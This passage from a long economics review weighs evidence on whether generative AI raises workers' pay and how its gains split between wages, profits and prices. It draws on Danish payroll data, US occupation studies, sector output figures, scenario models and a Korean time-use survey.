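and it multiplies this by the number of households expected to use AI. The realization factor, 27%, is the share of saved time that PwC counts as put to productive use. It comes from a Health Foundation study of how clinicians would use time freed by technology, which is a strange guide to what parents do with a spare half-hour.

PwC's other assumptions are also generous. Even the lowest time saving, 18% of four hours, is more than 40 minutes a day, which is hard to reconcile with the one or two quick tasks that most users reported to Ipsos. PwC assumes a 30% saving on household chores, which account for $162 billion, about half of the total. An assistant can plan a meal or explain a washing machine's error code, but it can't cook or fold laundry. PwC also assumes that adoption will rise from 11% to 40% by 2031. At 11%, the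 total would be about $91 billion.

Blank and colleagues count extra leisure as the benefit in their browsing study, but PwC gives households with more free time a lower realization factor because they are more likely to spend a saved hour on leisure. Counting every saved hour at the full wage would raise PwC's total from $330 billion to about $1.2 trillion.

Any such total comes from multiplying several uncertain numbers. If four of them are each 50% too high, the total is about five times the true figure. The wage is a particularly weak input, because it values an hour correctly only if the person could have worked that hour at that wage. A retired woman couldn't, and neither could most employees on fixed hours. Someone who saves ten minutes at a time may not be able to do anything useful with them.

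Some of the time that PwC counts as saved may also be time people would rather have kept. PwC counts $74 billion from spending less time on "social coordination", which includes keeping in touch with family. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks met others in person more often and felt slightly less lonely.

Valuing saved time at each person's wage also distorts who appears to benefit. If a lawyer who earns $100 an hour and a cleaner who earns $15 each save an hour on a school form, the lawyer's gain counts as nearly seven times the cleaner's, although both have one more free hour.

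## Payroll records: whether workers who use AI earn more

The first experiments with generative AI showed that it made people faster at their work, but the researchers did not test whether their market pay rose as a result. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents who had an AI assistant, and Noy and Zhang (2023) ran a randomised trial of ChatGPT on professional writing. The gains in trials like these often exceeded 15% (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*), and less experienced workers gained the most.

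Workers who get faster in a trial won't necessarily earn more. When support agents clear more calls, their employer can raise their wages, hire fewer of them or cut its prices, and most employers revise pay only about once a year. Researchers therefore need to know both who uses AI and what each person earns. Tax records contain earnings but not AI use, while people can report their AI use in surveys, but their answers about pay are unreliable. Humlum and Vestergaard combined the two sources in Denmark and found that, two years after ChatGPT came out, its users' pay had grown no faster than other workers'. American studies compare occupations rather than users, and their findings range from large gains to large losses.

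### Linking a survey to tax records

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) extends a 2025 paper by the same researchers with six more months of pay data. They invited 115,000 workers to a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, using the digital mailboxes through which Statistics Denmark can reach every Dane, and got about 25,000 complete answers each time. The 2024 respondents came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time: teaching, journalism, law, accounting, financial advice, marketing, human resources, office work, customer service, IT support and software development. The researchers then matched each person to the Danish tax authorities' monthly records of pay, hours and occupation, up to December 2024.

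Fewer than a quarter of those invited replied, and people who like AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. The researchers checked that respondents resembled the wider population in age, earnings and wealth. They also randomly varied the reward for taking part, and found that people who needed more persuading did not differ in ways that affected the results.

About 64% of the workers had used a chatbot for work at least once, and 16% used one every day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users in the same occupation, and other users earned about 4% more. But they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so these gaps don't show that chatbots raised their pay. Economists had earlier made the mistake of attributing a similar pay gap to computers. Krueger (1993) found that people who used computers at work earned more,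 and DiNardo and Pischke (1997) then found a similar premium for people who used pencils.

Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences:

effect on pay = change in users' pay − change in non-users' pay

Suppose a chatbot user earned $5,450 a month in November 2022 and a non-user earned $5,000, a gap of 9%. Two years later, after both got a 6% rise, they earn $5,777 and $5,300. The gap is still 9%, so the estimated effect is zero. The method works only if users' and non-users' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots. The non-users in this comparison did not use chatbots and had employers who did not encourage chatbot use.

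### Two years without a visible raise

The gaps between AI users and non-users in earnings, hourly wages, recorded hours and the chance of having a job did not change measurably after ChatGPT's launch. Humlum and Vestergaard's main estimates rule out an average effect on earnings larger than 2%.

A limit of 3% may be safer. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so the researchers subtracted a straight-line trend for users to get the 2% estimate. They fitted that trend to the whole period, so it would absorb part of any pay effect that built up slowly. They acknowledge this problem for their estimates of occupation changes. Their month-by-month estimates, which don't subtract a trend, rule out effects larger than 3%.

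An average that includes people who tried ChatGPT a few times could hide gains among serious users, so Humlum and Vestergaard looked for them. They found no difference in pay growth for daily users, people who had started by 2023, people who said a chatbot improved the quality of their work, or people who reported saving more than an hour on the days they used one. The last result is the most informative. Someone who saves 90 minutes of every eight-hour day frees 19% of her working time, and if even a quarter of that had turned into pay, she would be earning nearly 5% more.

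People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't in ways that affect later raises. An employer's decision to encourage chatbots depends less on any one worker's prospects than her own decision to use them does, so the researchers also compared everyone whose employer encouraged chatbots with everyone else, whether or not they used them. Encouragement raised the share of workers using chatbots by 36 percentage points, but pay did not differ between these two groups either.

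Rigid pay scales don't explain the result. Collective agreements set most Danish teachers' pay centrally, but software developers' pay is almost entirely open to local or individual negotiation. Developers and marketers also reported saving about 6% of their hours, against 0.7% for teachers. Yet the pay of developers and marketers who used AI did not diverge from that of non-users in the same occupation. The estimates for single occupations are imprecise, and in the 2025 version they could generally rule out only effects above 6%, so developers could have received a modest raise that the study didn't detect.

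Neither workers who took up chatbots on their own nor those whose employers encouraged them earned more, which is somewhat surprising given economic theory. If a worker becomes more productive through a skill she can take anywhere, rival employers should bid up her pay. Her employer has less reason to raise her pay if its own investment made her more productive, because she would lose that advantage by leaving. One possible reason for the lack of any gain is that a worker's potential replacements can use free chatbots too, so knowing how to use one isn't scarce.

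Humlum and Vestergaard suggest other reasons why pay hasn't changed. Workers may overestimate the time they save, and most said they spent the saved time on other job tasks. Managers may also be reluctant to reward the use of a tool they didn't provide. Some workers may accept unchanged pay because a chatbot makes the job more pleasant. That would be a real benefit, but surveys like Stanford's probably already count it.

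### Users who changed occupation

AI users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT came out. By December 2024, they were working more hours in their latest occupation than non-users, by about 4% of a full-time job. The moves were mostly into IT support and, to some extent, office work, where people can often choose their own tools and don't need a licence. Teachers and accountants, who need years of formal training, showed no such pattern.

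Users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. The comparison group is everyone in Denmark who had a job in both November 2022 and December 2024, most of whom stayed in the same occupation. People often change occupation because the new job pays better, whether or not they use a chatbot, so the gap is not evidence of a 12% raise from using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard don't report the relevant comparison, which is with non-users who also changed occupation. Only about 3 of the 12 points come from moving into occupations that pay more on average.

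It is also unclear whether chatbots helped people change occupation or whether people started using them because they were new to the job and needed help. The researchers accept that both are possible. Users and non-users had been changing occupation at similar rates before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that users are just people who tend to change occupation more often.

Even if AI caused all of the extra moves and each one brought the full 12 points, average pay among users would be only about 0.5% higher (4% of 12), a difference too small for the study to detect. Retraining with an AI assistant could matter more for pay if many more people do it, but in 2024 it was open to a small minority.

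### How much of the saved time turned into pay

In their 2025 paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that workers saved 2.8% of their hours, and that 3% to 7% of this gain reached them as higher pay. The yearly raise for a worker is then

extra pay = salary × share of time saved × pass-through

If a worker who earns $60,000 a year saves 3% of her time, that time is worth $1,800 a year to her employer at her wage. If 3% to 7% of that reaches her pay, she gets a raise of $54 to $126, or roughly 0.1% to 0.2%. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, so the raise would not cover it if she paid for her own assistant.

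| Share of time saved | Value at her wage | Raise at 3% pass-through | At 7% | At 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, about the Danish average | $1,800 | $54 | $126 | $468 |
| 20%, a hypothetical case | $12,000 | $360 | $840 | $3,120 |

The last column uses a rate that Balke and Lamadon (2022) found in Sweden for ordinary changes in a worker's own productivity. Estimates for changes in a whole firm's productivity are lower, usually 5% to 15%. So 3% to 7% is at the bottom of the usual range.

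The estimate that 3% to 7% of time savings pass through to earnings comes from survey answers, not the tax records. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers how much time chatbots saved them and how much, if at all, chatbots had affected their earnings. About 97% said their earnings had not changed. The pass-through estimate is the slope of a line fitted to the two sets of answers, and it was higher where employers encouraged chatbots. People are poor judges of how much time they save, and random errors in their answers flatten the line, so true pass-through could be higher. Workers also may not know why they got a raise. The researchers advise caution about the precise rates.

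The 2026 version no longer gives the 3% to 7% estimate in its main text, but it still reports workers' own estimates of how much chatbots raised their pay. On average, users whose employers encouraged chatbot use estimated a raise of 0.19%, and other users estimated 0.05%. On a $60,000 salary, those are raises of about $112 and $29, close to the earlier result.

The tax records are better evidence, but they allow a much wider range of raises. The largest, 2%, is $1,200 on a $60,000 salary, or two thirds of the $1,800 that the saved time is worth. The records therefore show that workers did not receive the whole gain, but they can't distinguish a third of it from nothing. Even if workers had received 26% of the gain, the Swedish rate, their pay would have risen by only about 0.8%, too little for Humlum and Vestergaard to detect. The claim that almost none of the gain reached pay depends on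 workers' own answers.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents such as Codex and ChatGPT Work could take over long tasks, so time savings may have grown a great deal since. If an agent frees a fifth of a worker's time, her raise would still be between $360 and $840 at the 2025 pass-through rates (second row of the table), and at least 93% of the gain would go elsewhere. Pass-through could also rise or fall once employers can see how much an agent does.

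### Pay in exposed American occupations

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) reached a much more positive conclusion for the United States in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. They estimated that ChatGPT's arrival raised average earnings in exposed occupations by $89 a week in 2010 prices, which is about $130 a week, or nearly $7,000 a year, in 2025 prices. Unemployment in those occupations hardly changed.

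Chen and colleagues did not know which workers used AI. They measured an occupation's exposure as the share of its standard tasks that appeared in a large sample of conversations with Claude, and called an occupation exposed if its share was above the median. Their earnings data cover January 2010 to August 2025 and come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate.

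Their method, synthetic difference-in-differences, compares each exposed occupation with a weighted mix of less exposed occupations whose earnings followed the same path before ChatGPT. If earnings then rise faster in the exposed occupation than in the mix, the difference is the estimated effect of AI. This is better than comparing groups whose earnings were already diverging, but the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that favoured the exposed occupations after November 2022.

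The $7,000 estimate is hard to believe as an effect of chatbots. It is almost 12% of a $60,000 salary, about four times the 3% of hours that Danish users reported saving, and US surveys found time savings similar to the Danish figure. The estimate also covers everyone in an exposed occupation, including people who never used AI, so the users' own gains would have to be even larger. The raw difference in earnings growth is smaller than the estimate. Between December 2022 and August 2025, weekly earnings rose by $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and by roughly $60 in the other half, a difference of $45 a week, or about $2,300 a year.

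A change in how the survey records high earnings may account for part of the gain. To protect privacy, the survey does not publish very high earnings exactly. Until April 2024 it recorded anyone above $2,884 a week as earning $2,884, and after that it used the average of the top 3% of earners. If 5% of an occupation's workers were above the old limit and the new rule recorded them as earning $2,000 a week more, the occupation's average pay would rise by $100 a week, or about $70 in 2010 prices, without anyone getting a raise. Exposed occupations are better paid, so the new rule affects them more, and their earnings pulled ahead mainly in 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues mention the change but don't report a test of its effect.

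Whether AI raises or lowers pay should depend on which tasks it takes over. In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, a paper for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) confirm that better educated and better paid people are more exposed to AI. In a summary for Equitable Growth, *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, they add that the effect on pay depends on how people use AI. If a shop owner automates a task by having a chatbot write all her product descriptions, a copywriter could earn less because she is no longer needed. AI could instead raise the copywriter's pay if it assists her, for example by helping her improve her own drafts.

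Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis for each kind of exposure and found mostly positive effects on earnings for both. If AI were causing the gains, occupations with more automated tasks should have done worse. The similar results suggest that the gains came from something else well-paid office jobs had in common. But the results may also be similar because occupations that depend on writing and coding probably score high on both measures.

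Other comparisons of occupations reach different results. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), from the investment firm Apollo, reports a wage loss in highly exposed occupations after 2023 of $28 billion a year or more across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 per worker. The calculation also uses difference-in-differences, so it has the same difficulty separating the effect of AI from other changes in office work. In Finland, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2025) found no difference in pay or hours between exposed and other occupations.

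### Why comparing users and comparing occupations can give different answers

| Study | Country | Comparison | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark | Users and non-users in the same occupation | None; more than 2% ruled out |
| Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Finland | Exposed and other occupations | None |
| Chen and colleagues | United States | More and less exposed occupations | About +$7,000 a year |
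| Apollo | United States | More and less exposed occupations | About −$4,800 a year |

Some of this disagreement comes from errors, since the two American figures can't both be right. But careful studies could also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose companies start using AI for routine translation and the going rate for translators falls by 10%, while plumbers' rates stay the same. A study comparing translators who use AI with those who refuse to would find no effect, because both groups lose 10%, but a study comparing translators with plumbers would find the full loss.

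The same thing can happen with gains. If AI makes a marketing department more profitable and the firm gives the whole department a 2% raise, comparing users with non-users in that department shows no effect on pay. Economists call an effect shared by both groups the "missing intercept".

Humlum and Vestergaard found that the 11 occupations they studied kept a steady combined share of about 20% of all Danish hours and earnings before and after ChatGPT. Total wage bills did not change at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. These findings make a large effect on whole occupations unlikely in Denmark up to 2024, although a loss in one of the 11 occupations could have been offset by a gain in another.

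The Danish payroll data cover employees, but freelancers may lose income first, because a client can stop sending work without the reason and notice an employer needs to cut a salary. According to Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 paper, Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for freelance work that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% on an online platform. Demand for some other freelance skills rose, and freelancers who lose clients on one platform may find them elsewhere, so these figures don't show how much any freelancer's total income fell.

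The Danish study is the best of the four for judging whether using an assistant raises pay. It identifies the people who use AI and follows them over time, taking their earnings from tax records rather than from memory. Its main weakness is its age.

### Young people who don't get hired

AI could reduce what workers earn without changing anyone's wage, if employers hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records up to June 2026 from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

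The 19% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment of young people rose by 5% in less exposed occupations and fell by 15% in exposed ones, the gap would be 19%. The actual gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. In that first version, according to Chen and colleagues, employment fell where AI automated tasks but not where it assisted people, and pay changed little at any level of exposure. Employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than by paying them less.

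Danish data that overlap with the early months of that first version's data cast doubt on AI as the cause. Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development, law and marketing. But Humlum and Vestergaard knew which workplaces encouraged chatbots, and the share of young workers did not fall faster there. Encouragement reduced it by at most a third of a percentage point. Since about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, AI adoption could explain no more than about 0.14 points of the drop in the overall share of young workers. That is less than a quarter of the actual drop, which was about 0.6 points from around 8%.

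Something other than AI, such as a weaker economy, may have slowed hiring in these occupations. Frank and colleagues (2026) argue that exposed jobs in the US were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. But the Danish result doesn't completely rule out AI as a cause. Around 41% of workers used chatbots even where employers did nothing to promote them, which makes the difference between the two kinds of workplace smaller. Humlum and Vestergaard also note that firms may have frozen hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, and their data would count such firms as not having adopted AI.

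The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones, and the American gap grew during that time. Adopting firms may not have been cutting junior jobs in 2024 but could have started since. Checking this would take a newer survey that links AI use at particular firms to their payrolls.

Hiring fewer junior workers can also make an occupation look better paid. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 are 8% of an occupation and earn 60% as much as their colleagues. If their number falls by 19%, average pay rises by about 0.6%, even though nobody has had a raise. This effect is too small to explain the $7,000 gain in the American estimate, but it is larger than the raise that Danish workers attributed to chatbots.

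It is harder to tell what happened to the pay of the young people who did get jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses public US data on the monthly earnings of new hires, but describes the data as "selected and imprecise". The data cover only new hires who stayed long enough to count as stable employees. If employers become choosier, average starting pay could rise while fewer people are hired.

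People who miss out on a job can lose far more than they gain from an AI assistant. A graduate who would have started on $50,000 loses about $190 in pay for each working day she spends looking for another job, while the median user in the Stanford survey values a year's access to AI at about $138. The Danish comparison of users and non-users would not include her, because Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed only people who already had a job in one of the 11 occupations.

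## Sector data: how the gain is split between wages, profits and prices

Industry-wide data capture effects that comparisons of individual workers miss, such as jobs that never opened and firms that grew. They also include the industry's output, so researchers can estimate how much of a gain went to its workers. Johnston and Makridis (2026) did this in *AI, Output, and Employment* with records covering nearly all US employers. In a ProMarket article about the study, they estimate that workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. This estimate depends on some doubtful steps and leaves out gains that reach customers as lower prices.

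### The same industry in different states

The records run from 2017 to 2024. To measure exposure, the researchers took scores for how much AI could do in each occupation and weighted them by each industry's mix of jobs in each state before the pandemic. The oil industries in Texas and Oklahoma, for example, have different exposure because they employ different mixes of programmers and bid writers. The researchers used the pre-pandemic mix so that later hiring decisions, which AI may have influenced, would not change the measure.

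The researchers also removed growth common to a whole state or industry. Suppose output in the Texas oil industry grew by 12%, while the average industry in Texas grew by 6%, oil grew by 5% nationally, and the average across all industries and states was 3%. Expected growth for Texas oil would be 6 + 5 − 3 = 8%, so it grew 4 percentage points more than expected. The researchers tested whether this excess growth was larger where exposure was higher.

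One standard deviation more exposure to AI, roughly the gap between an average industry and one more exposed than five in six others, was associated with about 10% more output by 2024. Employment was 3.9% higher and the total wage bill 4.8%. Employment rose by about 4% where AI needs a person to work with it, but did not change measurably where AI can do tasks alone, and total wages there fell slightly.

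### From 4.8% to 29 cents

Makridis and Johnston take wages to be about 60% of a sector's output, which gives

workers' part of the gain = 0.6 × 4.8% / 10% ≈ 0.29

An industry that produced $100 and paid $60 in wages would now produce $110 and pay $62.88. Its workers would get $2.88 of the extra $10.

The article also puts the fall in the labour share at "five percentage points" per standard deviation, but its figures imply about three, since $62.88 is 57.2% of $110. The labour share fell by about 5 percent, so the researchers probably confused percent with percentage points.

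The output figures differ more, at 7% in the working paper's abstract and 10% in the article. Perhaps 7% is the average since 2021 and 10% is the level by 2024. If the 4.8% rise in wages corresponds to the 7% rise in output, workers got 41 cents of each extra dollar and the labour share fell by only 1.2 points.

Most of the 29 cents went to additional staff. In the example, employing 3.9% more people at the old average wage would cost the industry an extra $2.34, leaving $0.54 for higher pay per worker. So about 5 cents of each extra dollar went into higher average pay. Many of the new employees would have earned something elsewhere, so the net gain to workers is smaller than 29 cents.

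Output per worker rose by about 5.9% and pay per worker by 0.9%, so pay rose about 15% as fast as productivity. That is at the top of the usual 5% to 15% range for whole firms. On this evidence, productivity gains from AI raise pay about as little as other productivity gains do.

### Did AI cause the growth?

The growth began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Makridis and Johnston attribute it to earlier products for businesses, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, the marketing writer Jasper and Microsoft applications built on GPT-3. They note that venture capital investment in AI start-ups rose by 139% that year. But investment reflects what investors expected, and Copilot was available only as a preview in 2021. Tools with so few users probably could not have changed the output of whole industries so soon.

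The pandemic is another possible explanation. Programmers, writers and analysts score high on AI exposure, and they can also work from home. An industry may have recovered faster in states where it employed many such workers, whether or not it used AI. The study's controls would not remove this advantage because it varies by industry and state, just as exposure does.

Few firms noticed gains near this size. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), more than 80% of the firms surveyed reported that AI had affected neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise output by 0.8% and productivity by 1.4%, and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise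 employment by 0.5%.

Executives may overlook small improvements spread over many tasks, and they can't report on firms that don't exist yet. Makridis and Johnston argue that new firms created many of the jobs. Even so, a 10% difference in output would be surprising if most managers had seen no change. If the executives' forecasts are right and pay per worker doesn't change, a labour share of 60% would fall to about 59.1%.

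Exposure is also a poor stand-in for use. Just over 21% of US businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, so most exposed employers probably weren't using it in 2024. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, measures actual use with Gallup surveys of workers. Industries whose workers used AI more often in 2025 and 2026 had grown faster since 2020. But the researchers measured use after the growth, so successful industries may simply have adopted more AI later. The pattern disappeared when they used employers' reports instead, though these varied only by industry, so oil companies in Texas and Oklahoma had the same figure.

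Makridis and Johnston say that the Danish study, which found no effect on chatbot users' pay, missed changes affecting a whole sector. Their own method can similarly miss changes affecting the whole country. If AI cut programmers' pay by 5% in every state, the controls for each industry and year would absorb the loss. And if firms in Texas, the more exposed state, used AI to win customers from firms in Oklahoma, the method would show a gain for Texas even though the country as a whole had gained nothing.

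### Whose pay rose

Makridis and Johnston also used census survey data on individuals. By 2023–2024, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with about 1% higher hourly wages.

| Group | Wage gain per standard deviation of exposure |
|---|---|
| College graduates | 1.4% |
| Workers without a degree | 0.46% |
| Aged 22–30 | 1.4% |
| Aged 31–65 | 0.95% |

The pay gain is worth $840 a year to a graduate on $60,000 and $184 to someone without a degree on $40,000. Black workers gained 1.4%, compared with 0.5% for others. The larger gain for young workers is hard to reconcile with the fall in their employment in jobs exposed to AI, unless employers had become more selective in hiring.

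The estimates became much larger when the researchers stopped comparing people within the same occupation. They conclude that many workers gained by moving into better-paid work, so someone who stayed in the same occupation probably gained less.

Makridis and Johnston also found that employment rose mainly in states where workers had changed jobs often in 2016–2019. In low-turnover states, employment did not rise and wages rose less. They therefore recommend easing rules that make it hard to change jobs, such as occupational licences. Their reasoning is plausible, since an employer has less need to share a gain with staff who can't easily leave. But high-turnover states may have attracted more firms and workers during the pandemic for other reasons.

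### The labour share of the whole economy

American workers' share of output at businesses outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, on the Commerce Department's measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 below half. The two figures differ partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their work.

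Most of the decline in the labor share happened before AI could have caused it. The share fell from 65% in the early 1950s to 54.1% in early 2026, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

The recent drop in the labour share comes largely from rising prices. The labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, businesses' labour cost per unit rose by 1.4% and their prices by 4.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This difference alone lowers the share by about 3%, or just under two percentage points. Prices would have risen more slowly if firms were cutting costs with AI and passing on the savings. The AI boom may still have contributed to the drop, because makers of scarce memory chips can charge high margins.

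Productivity also gives little sign that AI was the cause. It grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter, close to the long-run average of 2.2%. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. That could be the start of a larger effect, but quarterly figures vary a lot.

In *Unslicing the pie*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini estimated that AI innovation had reduced the labour share in European regions by 0.20 to 0.46 percentage points since 2000, from an average of 52%. Their data mostly predate chatbots, so the effect could be larger now, but it would have to be several times larger to explain the American drop.

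### Whether customers pay less

Gains can also reach people through cheaper goods and services. If competing translation agencies all save $10 on a job, they eventually have to cut their prices by about $10, because any agency that doesn't will lose customers. An agency with no rivals can keep more of the saving. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, its most profitable price drops by only $5.

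The best early evidence on prices comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's GDP figures. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares the 11 private industries in the sectors that used AI most with 50 others.

| Average price growth per year | Before 2022 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 1.2% | 2.3% |
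| Other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% |

Price growth sped up by 1.1 points in the AI-intensive industries and by 3.4 points in the others. The difference, about 2.3 points a year, is the estimated relationship with AI. The labour share also fell faster in the AI-intensive industries, by about 1.1 points a year. Highfill and Samuels caution that none of this shows AI was the cause.

The years 2022 and 2023 are a bad time for such a comparison because inflation was unusually high and hit some industries much harder than others. AI-intensive industries spend about 5% of their output's value on materials, compared with about a quarter elsewhere, so expensive materials hurt them less. Labour costs account for about half of the 2.3 points. Most of that half comes from workers without a degree, and the part from graduates is too small to distinguish from chance. Since chatbots mostly help with office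 work, which graduates do, the pattern fits a post-pandemic shortage of workers in restaurants and warehouses better than it fits savings from AI.

In a companion study, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels found that AI-intensive industries had become more productive and used fewer inputs. The results were weaker when they assumed a different date for when AI became widespread.

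Their price estimate pools 11 industries, so it can't show what happened to fees for translation, design or legal advice. Ordinary price statistics would also miss the largest savings. Someone who paid a translator $40 and now uses a free assistant saves $40, but translators' fees may not have changed. The average fee could rise if only difficult jobs still go to professionals. The fall in demand for freelance writing and translation suggests that many customers have made this switch. The Stanford total already includes their savings.

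Businesses buy much of the legal and software work, so households gain from cheaper services mainly through lower prices for what those businesses sell. If such work makes up 5% of a supermarket's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the supermarket can cut its prices by 0.5%. A family that spends $600 a month there would save $3 a month.

Even a modest price cut would change how the 71 cents is divided. Suppose the industry in the earlier example produces output worth $110 at the old prices but has cut its prices by 2%, so it takes in only $107.80. If wages rise by $2.88, customers gain $2.20 and owners gain $4.92, just under half of the $10. Makridis and Johnston can't separate out the customers' gain, because their controls absorb any price change that an industry makes nationwide.

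### Who owns the profits

Even without price cuts, some of the 71 cents would go to replacing worn-out equipment and paying taxes. Exposed firms also pay for their AI, and some of their suppliers, such as OpenAI, still lose money. The rest belongs to shareholders and other owners.

Barr's figures on household wealth give a rough idea of who these owners are. If the whole 71 cents became profit and reached American households in proportion to their wealth, the top tenth would get about 42 cents and the bottom half about 2 cents. The actual split is probably more unequal, because families in the middle hold much of their wealth in homes rather than shares. Some of the profit also goes to shareholders abroad.

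For a worker with savings, a rise in share prices can matter more than a raise. If she earns $60,000 and has $50,000 in a retirement fund invested in shares, a 1% raise gives her $600 a year, while a 5% rise in share prices adds $2,500 to her fund. A worker with the same salary and no savings gets only the $600.

### How forecast wages depend on assumptions

Economists who model larger effects of AI must also decide how to split them between workers and owners. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the US economy to 2030. It treats work as a collection of tasks and assigns each to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. As AI improves, capital takes over more office work, and some displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations.

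State of AI's *Anthropic Modeled the Future AI Economy* (2026) summarises a paper that considers three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. By 2030, GDP is 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Total labour income is only half a percent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher.

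Korinek and colleagues assume perfect competition, so prices equal costs and any gain in productivity must go to either workers or owners of capital. For small changes,

productivity gain = labour share × rise in wages + capital share × rise in the return on capital

Suppose productivity rises by 3% and the labour share is 60%. If investors can build new computers and data centres quickly, competition between them keeps the return on capital unchanged, and wages rise by 5%. If capital is so scarce that its return rises by 7.5%, wages don't rise. Korinek and colleagues expect workers to get the whole gain in the long run, but assume capital will still be fairly scarce in 2030.

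The forecast is very sensitive to how readily the supply of capital is assumed to expand. With the preferred value, average wages rise in all three scenarios. With half that value, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2% lower than without AI, even though GDP is 21.3% higher, and in the substantial scenario it is 1.6% lower. State of AI points out that Anthropic tells visitors to the public version of the model that wages rise in every scenario, which depends on the preferred value.

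Averages also hide a division between occupations. In the extreme scenario, pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs is 11.5% lower than without AI. In all other jobs, such as construction and care, it is 34% higher, because AI does not do that work and demand for it grows. About 62% of American workers are in the first group, so the typical worker loses while the average wage rises. How these workers lose depends on how quickly employers can cut pay:

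| Wages in the extreme scenario | Office workers' pay compared with no AI | Office workers' unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust freely | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Adjust at the preferred rate | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Adjust slowly | +2.8% | 24% |

In the last row, office workers' wages rose, but nearly a quarter of them had no job, so wages alone don't show whether they gained as a group.

The economy's total gain in the extreme scenario is nearly three times what office workers lose. The government could make up their losses with transfers worth about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. The model has no mechanism that would bring about these transfers, and governments have not paid compensation on that scale for earlier technologies.

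The model also assumes perfect competition, so AI companies and their customers earn no monopoly profits. If they did, workers could get less than the model predicts. Korinek and colleagues also assign no value to AI's use at home, so the benefit measured by the Stanford survey would add to their figures. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, and the flat wages recorded so far are compatible with all of them.

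## Time-use studies: whether workers keep the time they save

Workers whose pay stays flat can still gain if AI gives them back some of their time. Three studies disagree on whether it does. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a study for the Bank of Korea, concluded that Korean workers took the time mainly as leisure on the job. Most Danish chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they used the saved time for other tasks. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found that Americans in occupations exposed to AI were working longer and had less leisure. The results conflict less than the conclusions do, because the studies measured different things in different years.

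### What the Korean survey asked

Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 workers online in May and June 2025 and weighted the answers to match the Korean workforce by occupation, age and gender. Of these workers, 51.8% had used generative AI for work at some point and 37.4% in the past week.

Respondents reported their total weekly hours at work, then their actual working hours, excluding breaks and idle time. They chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and stated how AI had changed the weekly hours each one took, for example 30 minutes less a day over five days. For each respondent, Suh and Oh divided the total change by actual working hours. They also asked respondents to rate their current output, with their output before AI set at 100.

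People who had used AI in the past week saved 3.8% of their working time on average, or about 82 minutes for someone who actively works 36 hours. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the average saving was 1.4%. About half of the users saved roughly nothing, while a few saved more than 20%. A single task typically accounted for 70% of a person's saving. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8% less time, but a few tasks, such as handling customer complaints, took longer.

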